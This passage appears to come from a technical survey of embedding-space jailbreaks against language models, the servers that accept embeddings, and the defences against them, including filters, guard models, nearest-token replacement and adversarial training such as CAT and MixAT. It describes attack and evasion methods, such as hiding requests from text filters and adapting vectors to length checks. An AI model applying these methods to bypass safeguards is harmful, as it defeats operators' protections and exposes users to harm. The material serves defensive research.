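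A closed service also withholds gradients, though this may matter less than it seems. The attack in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. It adds random noise to the embeddings of a harmful request and tries again until the model gives a harmful answer. On each of six small open models, this eventually worked for all 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Repetition alone doesn't explain the result, because asking Llama 3.1 8B up to 20 times without noise worked for only 8 per cent of requests.

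The main comparison in that study makes the noise method look better than it is. Schwinn's attack had an average success rate of 81.0 per cent and a text-suffix attack 75.2 per cent, both with 20 runs per request. Noise needed up to 160 attempts on one model, although it had succeeded on 93 per cent of that model's requests within 20. Two of the six models complied with nearly everything even without an attack. Some of the requests are also fairly mild. On Llama 3.1 8B, those that succeeded only with noise included requests for a treatment plan for a person with AIDS and a bot that recommends investments.

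Dubey and colleagues show that a person who can alter embeddings may not need gradients. Users of a text interface can't use this method because they can only enter real tokens.

The provider of a closed service can also limit how many attempts a user makes and watch for suspicious patterns. FAR.AI expects an attacker who fails with one model to try others until either they find a weak one or security staff notice them. The Leaderboard's prices reflect how hard a jailbreak is to find but don't include the risk that the provider suspends the account first.

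Finally, a provider can respond to a known jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter, but this helps only if the provider does it. When Struppek and colleagues tested a service that DeepSeek controlled, a jailbreak already public for DeepSeek's previous model still worked on every request.

A closed model may also offer more than a text interface. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI reported that fine-tuning could still make the latest tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with harmful requests. The models it tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Customers could therefore get round the refusals without access to the embedding input.

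### From open models to closed ones

Embedding access to open models could still endanger closed ones if attackers could turn the attack embeddings into text that works as a jailbreak. Schwinn and colleagues tried replacing each attack embedding with the nearest real token, but the resulting text didn't work, as earlier researchers had also found. Embedding attacks seem to depend on precision that is lost when the embeddings are replaced with tokens.

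An indirect route worked better. Schwinn and colleagues used an embedding attack to stop Llama 2 from refusing, then asked it to write text jailbreaks for requests that hadn't been used to find the attack. With 200 candidates for each request, the success rate was 43.6 per cent. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write the jailbreaks, and the rate was zero. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that this route might also work on closed models, but their experiment didn't include one.

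Text jailbreaks can keep working on later models, as the one made for DeepSeek-V3.2 did, but both models in that case came from the same developer, so it is weak evidence about Claude or GPT. FAR.AI's July tests don't show whether jailbreaks transfer from open models to closed ones, because FAR.AI attacked each closed model directly and didn't develop the attacks on an open one first. If attackers can use an open model to jailbreak closed ones, they hardly need embedding access to do it. They only need an open model that will write jailbreaks, and fine-tuning can produce one too.

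## Services that accept embeddings, and the safeguards they can place on them

A company can let customers send embeddings to a model without giving them its weights. Most companies don't, and *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) describes embedding attacks as impractical in the real world because attackers usually have access only to text. That is true of the best-known chatbots, but some common programs for running models on a server can accept embeddings over a network. These programs work the same way whether or not the weights are public, so a company could turn the option on for a private model too.

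### Software that accepts embeddings

vLLM has two interfaces for this. One takes the whole input as a grid of vectors, and the customer has to include everything the model expects, even the system prompt (standing instructions that normally come from the operator). The other takes a conversation in which any message can mix text with vectors. Both work only if the person running the server has turned the option on.

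NVIDIA offers the same option in NIM, its software for hosting models, and AWS offers it for servers that use its own AI chips. Both rely on vLLM. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* gives the example of a system that has already turned an image or a retrieved document into embeddings and needs to pass them to the model. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* mentions caching the embeddings of frequently used material so that a company computes them only once. Companies can also send soft prompts this way. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to hide a system prompt, replacing its words with vectors that affect the model similarly but that outsiders can't easily read.

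NVIDIA also recommends embeddings for privacy, calling them "a secure alternative to traditional text prompts". On their own, they provide very little privacy, because the embedding table of an open-weight model is public and the operator can look up which token each vector belongs to. A customer who wants privacy has to disguise the vectors in a way that the model can still process.

Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, tried to keep customers' prompts private when using Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. They trained a small network that runs on the customer's computer and alters the embeddings before sending them. The model's accuracy on 1,490 multiple-choice questions fell only from 82.3 to 80.7 per cent. But an attacker with a copy of the network, or of another one trained the same way, could recover all 2,794 of the disguised tokens in a set of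 96 prompts.

Other designs change the model as well. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) compresses the prompt's embeddings, adds random noise and trains the server's model to work from the result. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) points out that any such system has to send much more data than one that sends text. An embedding for Qwen3.8-27B has 5,120 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each, while the word piece it stands for usually takes up a few bytes.

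### Who could attack such a service

An attacker who uses gradients to prepare embeddings needs a copy of the model or a very similar one. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained sets of 80 attack embeddings on one language model and tried them on others whose embeddings had the same length. The attacks rarely made an unrelated model more harmful. But they transferred among 13 versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different material or for different lengths of time. Many attacks worked as well on another version as on the one they were made for.

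A private model with no public relatives is fairly well protected against attacks prepared elsewhere, even if its operator accepts embeddings. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and hosts the result is more exposed, because an attacker can develop attacks on the public version first.

Someone who already has the public version of a model could attack that copy, so attacking the hosted version makes sense only if it offers some advantage. For example, the hosted version may have been trained on private data or have access to the company's other software, or the model may be too large for the attacker's own hardware.

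### Software faults are a separate problem

Accepting embeddings has also led to ordinary security flaws in vLLM. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the first. vLLM loaded tensors (grids of numbers) sent by users without checking them properly. A malformed tensor could make the server write outside the memory set aside for it, which could crash the server and might have let the sender run their own code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1.

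The fix in 0.11.1 only turned the option off by default, so an operator who turned it back on still risked crashes, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a security advisory from January. In June 2026, NVD recorded the missing check as a separate flaw affecting versions before 0.13.0.

Two more flaws followed that summer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a request containing only embeddings could shut down the whole server when it was running certain models. MITRE's *vLLM denial of service via prompt embeds on M-RoPE models* (2026) classes this as a "reachable assertion" rather than a memory fault, meaning that a user could trigger an internal check that stops the program. Version 0.24.0 fixed it. In August, NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) reported that malformed tensors could still get past the newer checks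 if the server was processing several embedding inputs at once. Version 0.26.0 fixed that flaw.

These flaws threaten the computer that runs the model and would matter just as much if the model had no safety training, so they are not jailbreaks. A jailbreak through embeddings can use a well-formed tensor that the server processes as intended. The harm comes from the model's answer, so installing every update doesn't make an operator safer from jailbreaks.

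### Why filters on requests stop working

Many chatbot providers run separate filters on requests, but these filters read text. If a customer sends only embeddings, the server receives a grid of numbers and a few settings, such as the maximum length of the answer, so the filter has no text to check. Basic records can also be inaccurate. NVIDIA warns that its software may report a prompt length of zero tokens for these requests, because it doesn't count tokens from embeddings.

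When an input mixes text and embeddings, a filter can check only the text. In the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, the harmful request stays in ordinary words, so a filter could catch it. But anyone with the embedding table can convert those words to embeddings too, which would hide them from the filter.

An operator could try to turn the embeddings back into text and filter that. This is easy if they come straight from the model's embedding table. If the customer has disguised them for privacy, recovering the text would defeat the purpose of the service. A stronger disguise hides more of the request from the operator, whether it is a medical question or a plan for a crime.

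### Limiting access and checking the format

The simplest safeguard is to leave the option off. Customers can then attack the model only through text and any other inputs the service accepts. The operator loses some of the uses described above, but not necessarily all. In NVIDIA's design, a separate program between the customer and the model can turn text into embeddings and pass them to the model. If that program accepts only text from outside, the operator can still use cached embeddings and soft prompts internally.

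Operators can also limit embedding inputs to people they trust. vLLM advises this, though its stated reason is that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server. The limit also means that fewer people can attempt a jailbreak, and the operator knows who they are. The protection depends on which users the operator trusts and how secure their accounts are. Anyone with permission to send requests could exploit the flaw that INCIBE described in July.

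A service can validate each tensor by confirming that it has the right shape and a legitimate internal structure. This takes little compute and is necessary to prevent crashes, but it does nothing against jailbreaks, because almost any list of 5,120 ordinary numbers is a valid embedding for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Replacing each vector with its nearest token

A stricter measure is to replace every incoming vector with the closest row of the embedding table. If *z* is the vector and *W*ₜ is the row for token *t*, the server finds

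$$t^*(z) = \arg\min_t \lVert z - W_t \rVert$$

and gives the model the row for *t*\* in place of *z*. Yuan and colleagues suggested this as a topic for future research on defending against their own attack, in which hidden code shifts the embeddings of ordinary text. In that case the original words exist, and the shift is small enough that the nearest token may well be the right one. On a server that accepts embeddings, there may never have been any words.

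A small example shows both the protection and the drawback. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers: "tea" at (2, 0), "salt" at (0, 2), "rice" at (−2, 0) and "oil" at (0, −2). Suppose the model refuses a harmful request unless the numbers in the vector after it add up to more than 2.5. No token's numbers add up to more than 2, so no single token will jailbreak this model. The table shows what happens to four vectors that customers might send.

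| Vector sent | Purpose | Nearest token and distance | Result of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.2) | Jailbreak, with a sum of 2.7 | "tea", 1.30 | The sum falls to 2 and the model refuses |
| (0.9, 0.8) | Soft prompt for sorting complaints | "tea", 1.36 | The soft prompt stops working |
| (1.4, 0.3) | The word "tea", lightly disguised | "tea", 0.67 | The model gets the right word, but so does the operator |
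| (0.8, 1.1) | The word "tea", heavily disguised | "salt", 1.20 | The model gets the wrong word |

Once the server has replaced the vectors with tokens, customers can do no more than they could by choosing tokens directly, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks. A request filter can also read the recovered text. Schwinn and colleagues found that their attacks stopped working when they replaced the embeddings with tokens, as an earlier section described. The server should exclude the special tokens that mark who is speaking in a conversation, since a text interface wouldn't normally let users enter them.

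Text jailbreaks remain possible even if a service replaces each submitted vector with the nearest token embedding. An attacker who knows about the replacement can search for vectors that still work after it, which is roughly what PEZ does. Searching among tokens is harder than searching over arbitrary vectors, but the safeguard achieves very little for models that are vulnerable to simple text jailbreaks.

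Comparing one vector with all 248,320 rows of Qwen3.8-27B's embedding table adds little computation. It takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, while running one token through the model takes roughly 27 billion.

A much bigger drawback is that replacement removes most of the reasons to accept embeddings. Soft prompts and embeddings made from images would stop working. Cached embeddings of plain text would still work, but the customer could get the same result by sending the text. In Roopa and Roopa's main test, replacement would have turned about 30 per cent of the disguised tokens into the wrong token, and the operator could have read the other 70 per cent.

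The same experiment shows that altering a vector can affect the answer even if its nearest token stays the same. When Roopa and Roopa applied their disguise at half strength, every vector was still nearest to its original token, yet the model got 33 of the 1,226 questions it had answered correctly without the disguise wrong. Replacing each vector with that of its nearest token would have completely reversed the changes, but a check limited to which token was nearest would have found nothing unusual.

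### Flagging vectors that look unusual

An operator who wants to keep accepting soft prompts could reject only vectors that are unusually long or far from every token embedding. This would catch careless attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trained attack embeddings to make a model give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Without any limit, some grew to more than 1,000 times the length of a normal embedding.

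But attackers can adapt to a check on vector length. In the same study, one version of the attack repeatedly shortened its vectors to the average length of an ordinary embedding. With enough vectors, it was still quite effective, even when the model spent more time reasoning. A single shortened vector remained fairly far from any real token, so measuring distance from real tokens would catch some attacks that measuring length would miss. However, successful attack vectors can also lie very close to ordinary embeddings.

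In the two-number example, suppose the server rejects any vector more than 1 away from the nearest token. It would block both the jailbreak at (1.5, 1.2) and the company's soft prompt. The attacker could switch to (2.26, 0.26), which has a sum of 2.52 and is 0.37 from "tea". To rule out every jailbreak near "tea", the operator would have to lower the limit to about 0.35, which would also block the lightly disguised word at (1.4, 0.3).

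Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and nobody can draw the boundary between refusal and compliance so neatly, but the trade-off is similar. Soft prompts and disguised embeddings are unusual by design, so a strict limit blocks legitimate customers who use them, while a loose one leaves room for attackers. An operator with a few known customers could do better by learning what their normal inputs look like, or by approving particular soft prompts in advance.

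### Screening the answers

Even when a request arrives as embeddings, the model's answer is text that the operator can read. A separate guard model can check the answer and replace it with a refusal if it is harmful. This is the most promising safeguard for a service that accepts arbitrary embeddings, because the operator doesn't need to understand the input.

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, measured the effects of adding a guard to small models of the kind that run on phones. With a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the guard raised the share of safe responses to HarmBench requests from 71 to 99 per cent. It also doubled the memory required and more than doubled the computation, from 2.15 to 4.60 billion operations per token. The guard checks only complete answers, so the user waits longer for the first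 word.

These figures probably overstate how well a guard would protect a server that accepts embeddings. The guard in the study received both the request and the answer. If the request is a grid of numbers, the guard can use only the answer, and some answers are hard to judge without the question. The study also tested the guard on ordinary text requests rather than embedding attacks. Alfarra and colleagues note that other researchers have found ways to get harmful answers past guard models.

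The measured improvement also depends on the judge. The 71 and 99 per cent figures came from a judge that was a larger model from the same family as the guard. A judge from another family rated 92.25 per cent of the unprotected model's responses as safe, which leaves much less room for improvement.

### Adding a protective soft prompt

Running a guard model takes a lot of computing resources for a phone, so Alfarra and colleagues tried to get some of its benefit from a soft prompt. They trained 100 embeddings, placed in front of each request, to make the model refuse when the guard model would have intervened and otherwise answer as before. The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

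| Llama 3 3B | Model alone | With guard model | With soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion operations per token | 6.24 | 8.68 | 6.80 |
| Harmless requests refused | 27.25% | 35.90% | 36.10% |
| Safe responses under a text jailbreak | 37% | – | 77% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 52.5% | – | 48.5% |

The soft prompt increased computation by about 9 per cent and memory use by less than 1 per cent. It more than doubled the share of safe responses under the text jailbreak "Do Anything Now", but nearly a quarter of the responses to that jailbreak were still unsafe. The model became slightly worse at mathematics and at following instructions. It also refused more harmless requests, though about as many as it did with a guard.

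The training method has a large effect. With another version of the soft prompt, the model had similar protection but refused 84.6 per cent of harmless requests. Random embeddings may make a model less safe. In a separate experiment, the one-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 49.75 per cent of the time with an untrained soft prompt and 71 per cent of the time without one.

Other researchers have used protective embeddings against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) recommends five trained embeddings. Developers can add them when security matters and leave them out otherwise.

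On a server that accepts embeddings, a protective soft prompt would enter the model in the same form as an attack. The model has no built-in rule prioritising the operator's vectors over the customer's, so an attacker can look for embeddings that cancel the protection. Alfarra and colleagues expect that a strong enough attacker with full access to the model could do this, but they tested only text requests and jailbreaks.

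The operator also has to add the soft prompt on the server, after the customer's input arrives. With vLLM's simpler interface, the customer supplies the whole input, including the system prompt, so the operator can't assume it contains any protective instructions. Someone who runs the model at home can leave out this safeguard and all the others.

### Images on closed models

Many closed services accept pictures, which are a nearly continuous input. A pixel usually has three colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so one of Gemma 4's patches of 48 by 48 pixels contains 6,912 values, or 55,296 bits. That is close to the raw capacity of a free embedding in Gemma 2 9B, although the user controls only the pixels and not the resulting vector.

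Gradient searches work well on images when the attacker has the model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, made jailbreak images for more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was made for, and one image could jailbreak eight models at once. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or image encoder.

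Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred only between very closely related models. They used an AI judge to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. With an attack image, the target model's answers scored about 87.5 per cent, while answers from models with the same starting point but some additional training data scored 40 to 60 per cent. Without the image, those models scored about 15 per cent. Images optimised against eight closely related models together worked almost perfectly on most of the remaining ones. A user of a closed service normally has no such related models to practise on.

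Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation. Two models can give the same answers while representing information differently inside. In a simplified version, the second model's internal numbers are a random rotation of the first's. A change to the text affects both models equally, because they compute the same function. A change to the internal numbers is different, since a direction that matters in one model may mean almost nothing in the other. If an attack on the first model uses the most effective direction, its relative effect on the second is

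$$\frac{\text{effect on second model}}{\text{effect on first model}} = \cos\theta, \qquad \text{average of } |\cos\theta| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

where θ is the angle between the directions that matter in the two models and *d* is the number of internal values. With 5,120 values, the average effect is about 1.1 per cent of the original, and half the time it pushes the wrong way. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the figure is only illustrative. Gupta and colleagues argue that images behave like internal changes because each model has its own way of turning pictures into vectors.

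Newer attacks have had more success. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used one open model to make a single image, then tested it on five others. The image raised the average attack success rate on AdvBench requests from 6 to 52 per cent. On three small closed models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), the average rose from 20 to 32 per cent. The closed-model test left out the most harmful requests and, judging by the percentages, probably used only about 50 requests per model.

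The image that transferred contained patterns resembling letters. This fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation, because many models learn to read text in images, even if they represent it differently inside. The letter-like patterns also make the attack less like an embedding attack, which can use numbers that have no meaning outside one model.

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak images on more recent closed models. The images succeeded more often than an older method that writes part of the request inside a picture, by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new method also learned from how the target models responded to earlier jailbreak images, so these results don't measure transfer from open models alone. They do show that withholding the weights doesn't fully protect a service that accepts pictures.

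### Sound

Audio gives users similar freedom, because a recording contains thousands of adjustable values per second. *GRM* (2026) altered recordings to jailbreak four audio models and found that the changes usually worked best on the model they were made for. Changes made for Qwen2.5-Omni were a partial exception, with success rates of about 70 per cent on two other models. They also damaged the speech, raising the rate of misheard words to 43 per cent on one of those models and 29 per cent on the other.

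Attackers targeting closed models may gain more from changing how a request is spoken than from altering fine details of the sound. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) added changes in wording and delivery to an existing audio attack. Across three collections of harmful requests, this raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o Realtime by 6.7 to 10.7 per cent relative to the original rate. The study found speaking style more transferable than direct changes to the sound wave. Attacks that change speaking style require neither the model's weights nor control over individual embeddings.

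## Adversarial training on altered embeddings

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. This changes the model's weights, so every copy includes whatever resistance the model learned. Filters, guard models and protective soft prompts work alongside the model, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

Several adversarial training methods use embedding attacks because they are quick to generate. Researchers mostly want these methods to help models resist jailbreaks that people type, and mostly test them on those. There is little evidence on whether the methods also protect against someone who can supply embeddings directly, and what exists is discouraging.

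### The training objective

Adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers. It combines an inner search for the input change that does the most damage with an outer search for weights that perform well despite that change.

Let θ stand for the weights, *E* for the embeddings of a harmful request, *y* for a harmful answer and *r* for a refusal. If an attacker changes the embeddings by Δ, the loss is

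$$\ell_\theta(E+\Delta) = \log p_\theta(y \mid E+\Delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid E+\Delta)$$

A high loss means that the model favours the harmful answer over the refusal. The developer also needs ordinary requests *q* with good answers *a*, and looks for

$$\min_\theta \left\{ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{harmful}} \; \max_{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(E+\Delta) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ordinary}} \log p_\theta(a \mid q) \right\}$$

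The inner maximum is the bounded attack described earlier, in which no embedding moves further than ε. The last term preserves usefulness, because without it a model could score very well by refusing everything.

A training step begins with a batch of requests, some harmful and some ordinary. For each harmful request, the program looks up the embeddings and adjusts them to make the harmful answer more likely, keeping the weights fixed. If a change exceeds the limit ε, the program shrinks it to ε. The program then keeps the altered embeddings fixed and adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The same adjustment makes good answers to the ordinary requests more likely, and the program doesn't alter the embeddings of those requests. The next step starts a new attack, because changes that worked on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

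In practice, training only approximates the formula. The inner search takes a few gradient steps, so it may miss the worst change. It is also usually designed only to make the harmful answer more likely, rather than to maximise the whole loss.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model represents each request as two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and refuses whenever 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ exceeds a threshold *b*. A harmful request at (1, 1) scores 1.4, so its margin above the threshold is 0.2 if *b* is 1.2 and 0.5 if *b* is 0.9. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, moving a request by some distance can lower its score by at most that distance. The margin is therefore the smallest distance the request must move to avoid refusal.

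| Input | Score | Threshold 1.2 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request at (1, 1) | 1.40 | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same, after the worst change of size 0.3 | 1.10 | Complies | Refuses |
| The same, after the worst change of size 0.6 | 0.80 | Complies | Complies |
| Harmless request at (0.5, 0.9) | 1.02 | Answers | Refuses |

Lowering the threshold protects the model against the smaller change but not the larger one, and the model now refuses a harmless request. The usefulness term penalises that refusal. With ε at 0.3, any threshold between 1.02 and 1.10 would satisfy both parts of the objective, but with ε at 0.5 the threshold would have to fall below 0.9, and the model would refuse the harmless request.

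Training could also change the numbers 0.6 and 0.8, which would rotate the boundary and leave a little more room. But the harmful and harmless requests are only 0.51 apart, so a model that refused everything within a greater distance of the harmful request would also refuse the harmless one, whatever the shape of its boundary.

### CAT and CAPO

Researchers had trained earlier language models such as BERT on altered embeddings, often to improve general performance. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues applied the idea to jailbreaks, to find out whether a chat model trained against altered embeddings would also resist text attacks.

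Training on altered embeddings was attractive because it took much less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trained a model on adversarial suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues counted about 166 million passes through the model for R2D2, compared with 234,000 and 553,000 for their own two methods. Updating Mistral 7B's weights on a single batch took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either of the new methods.

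The first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), follows the objective above. The refusal is always the same short apology, and the training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. CAT largely stops training the model to refuse once the refusal is likely enough and the harmful answer unlikely enough, because models trained further tended to refuse ordinary requests.

The second method, CAPO, drops the ordinary examples and uses the original model as an anchor. If *p*₀ is the probability under the original model, CAPO minimises

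$$\left( \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid E+\Delta)}{p_0(r \mid E)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid E+\Delta)}{p_0(y \mid E)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

Together, the two logarithms measure how much more the new model favours refusal under attack than the original did without one. CAPO's target for this gain is exactly 1/(2β), where the developer sets β. CAPO penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, so training does not push the model to refuse ever more strongly.

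Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 HarmBench requests, and the table shows three of them. It covers token suffixes, AutoDAN, which evolves a written prompt by mutation and selection, and PAIR, in which another AI model keeps rewriting the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

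| Model and training | Token suffix | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
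| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

(The paper is inconsistent in two places. Its table labels the Zephyr model CAPO where the text says CAT, and the text puts PAIR's success against R2D2 at 40 per cent.)

Training against embedding attacks also made models more resistant to text attacks. Suffix attacks became much less successful on all five models, and on Llama 2 their success rate fell from 42.5 to 5 per cent. When the researchers ran CAPO's training without the embedding attacks, the suffix success rate changed by only 2.5 points, so the improvement came mainly from including those attacks.

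Results are mixed against PAIR, a more natural sort of attack. CAT barely protected Mistral and did not protect Phi-3-Mini at all. Even against the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini, which had a row of zero attack success rates, a prompt padded with examples of compliant answers succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time.

The trained models lost at most 3.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Conversational ability declined more, with Zephyr's score on a ten-point test falling from 7.28 to 5.51. This kind of damage can go unnoticed in exams because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks each speaker's turn. The R2D2 model did well on MMLU but refused more than half of the harmless requests in chat.

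These models' refusals depended partly on phrasing. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models and the R2D2 model would refuse a command but accept the same request put as a polite question. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked "Could you please", and it did the same with dangerous requests.

### Changing the layers instead

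Latent adversarial training alters the activations inside the model's layers instead of the embeddings that enter the model. Its objective has the same two-part structure.

Casper and colleagues introduced an untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Their attack makes the correct output less likely, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance how the model might fail. But the training can't use such knowledge when the developer has it.

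The targeted version steers the model towards a particular bad behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri et al. (2024) report that it made models more resistant to jailbreaks than R2D2 did, with orders of magnitude less computation. They also used it to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour, and to make unlearning harder to reverse.

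Other researchers have had trouble repeating the jailbreak results. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány and colleagues tested models with direct requests and six text attacks, and counted a request as a failure if any of the seven worked. The latent-trained Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri's group had released failed on 40 per cent of requests, and a version that Dékány and colleagues trained with the public code failed on 67.5 per cent. On Zephyr, one variant of the method gave almost no protection. Another cut the failure rate to 52.5 per cent, but the model's MMLU score dropped to 22.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

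### Starting from rewritten requests

CAT also does poorly on the "any attack" measure. It resists suffixes and AutoDAN, but an attacker who can try several methods needs only one that works. When Dékány and colleagues retrained Zephyr with CAT, PAIR alone succeeded on 55 per cent of requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 67.5 per cent.

Their explanation is that CAT explores only the neighbourhood of each original request, while a good rewording can lie far outside it. Their own method, MixAT, therefore moves the starting point. In half of its training batches, the program first rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques, then looks for the worst embedding change around the new wording. The other half works as in CAT. If *R*(*x*) is the set of rewordings of a request *x*, the attack in the first half can reach

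$$\{\, E(x') + \Delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The table compares the two methods, with CAT retrained by the same team. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked. The last three give the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests come from XSTest, a collection designed to detect excessive refusal.

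| Model | Attacked: original | Attacked: CAT | Attacked: MixAT | Answered: original | Answered: CAT | Answered: MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 67.5 | 15 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 82.5 | 25 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

MixAT gives far more protection than CAT at about the same refusal rate, so its advantage doesn't come just from refusing more. However, three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests, which few companies would accept in a chatbot.

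When Dékány and colleagues trained models only on reworded requests, at least one attack still worked on 70 to 100 per cent of requests. The figure fell to 22.5 per cent for Zephyr and 37.5 per cent for Llama 3 when they trained on both rewording and embedding changes, but as separate attacks. Training on attacks that combined the two worked best.

Generating attacks during training also helps. A version of MixAT that generated them all in advance, against the untrained model, had roughly twice the failure rate on both Zephyr and Llama 3. Training Zephyr with the full method still cost only about $11, compared with an estimated $192 for R2D2. Adding some token suffixes to the training attacks lowered Zephyr's failure rate to 7.5 per cent but raised the cost to about $80.

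Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training covers too little of what people might actually write. They note that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests put in the past tense or translated into another language. They use a second language model to generate varied, realistic prompts, then apply the embedding attack to those prompts. They report much better resistance than earlier methods achieved.

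### Why it might work on text at all

Altered embeddings needn't match any token, so a model could in principle learn to resist them and remain just as open to ordinary text jailbreaks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), Fu and Wang offer an explanation of why training on altered embeddings can also help against text jailbreaks, based on a transformer simple enough to analyse mathematically.

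The model's attention step leaves out the usual non-linear function. The model receives *N* worked examples of a numerical pattern and must predict the answer to a new case. During training, an attacker can change the embedding of every example by up to ε. During testing, the attacker instead changes the last *M* examples by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them. These changes stand in for a jailbreak suffix.

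Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's average error *R* under the second attack:

$$R \;\le\; C_1 \, \frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + C_2$$

The constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ account for all other factors. The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained model's embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε in training increases the denominator and lowers the limit, so training against embedding changes improves the guarantee against changes to the original input.

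The formula also gives a better result when the embedding matrix stretches all directions about equally. For two directions, with ε and ρ set to zero, the fraction equals 2 if both singular values are 1, but 257 if one is 2 and the other 0.5.

The model is very different from a chatbot, since it predicts numbers and has nothing to refuse. Fu and Wang also had to replace the training problem with an easier one that they could solve exactly. Their result gives only an upper bound on the error, and *C*₂ doesn't shrink as ε grows. The singular values are those of the trained model, so changing ε might change them too.

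Fu and Wang used the theory to design ER-CAT, which is CAT with an added penalty for uneven singular values. They tested both methods on six models against six text attacks, with 100 harmful requests and five answers to each. The table shows the average success rate across the six attacks. Usefulness is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

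| Model | Attack success: CAT | Attack success: ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | Usefulness: CAT | Usefulness: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
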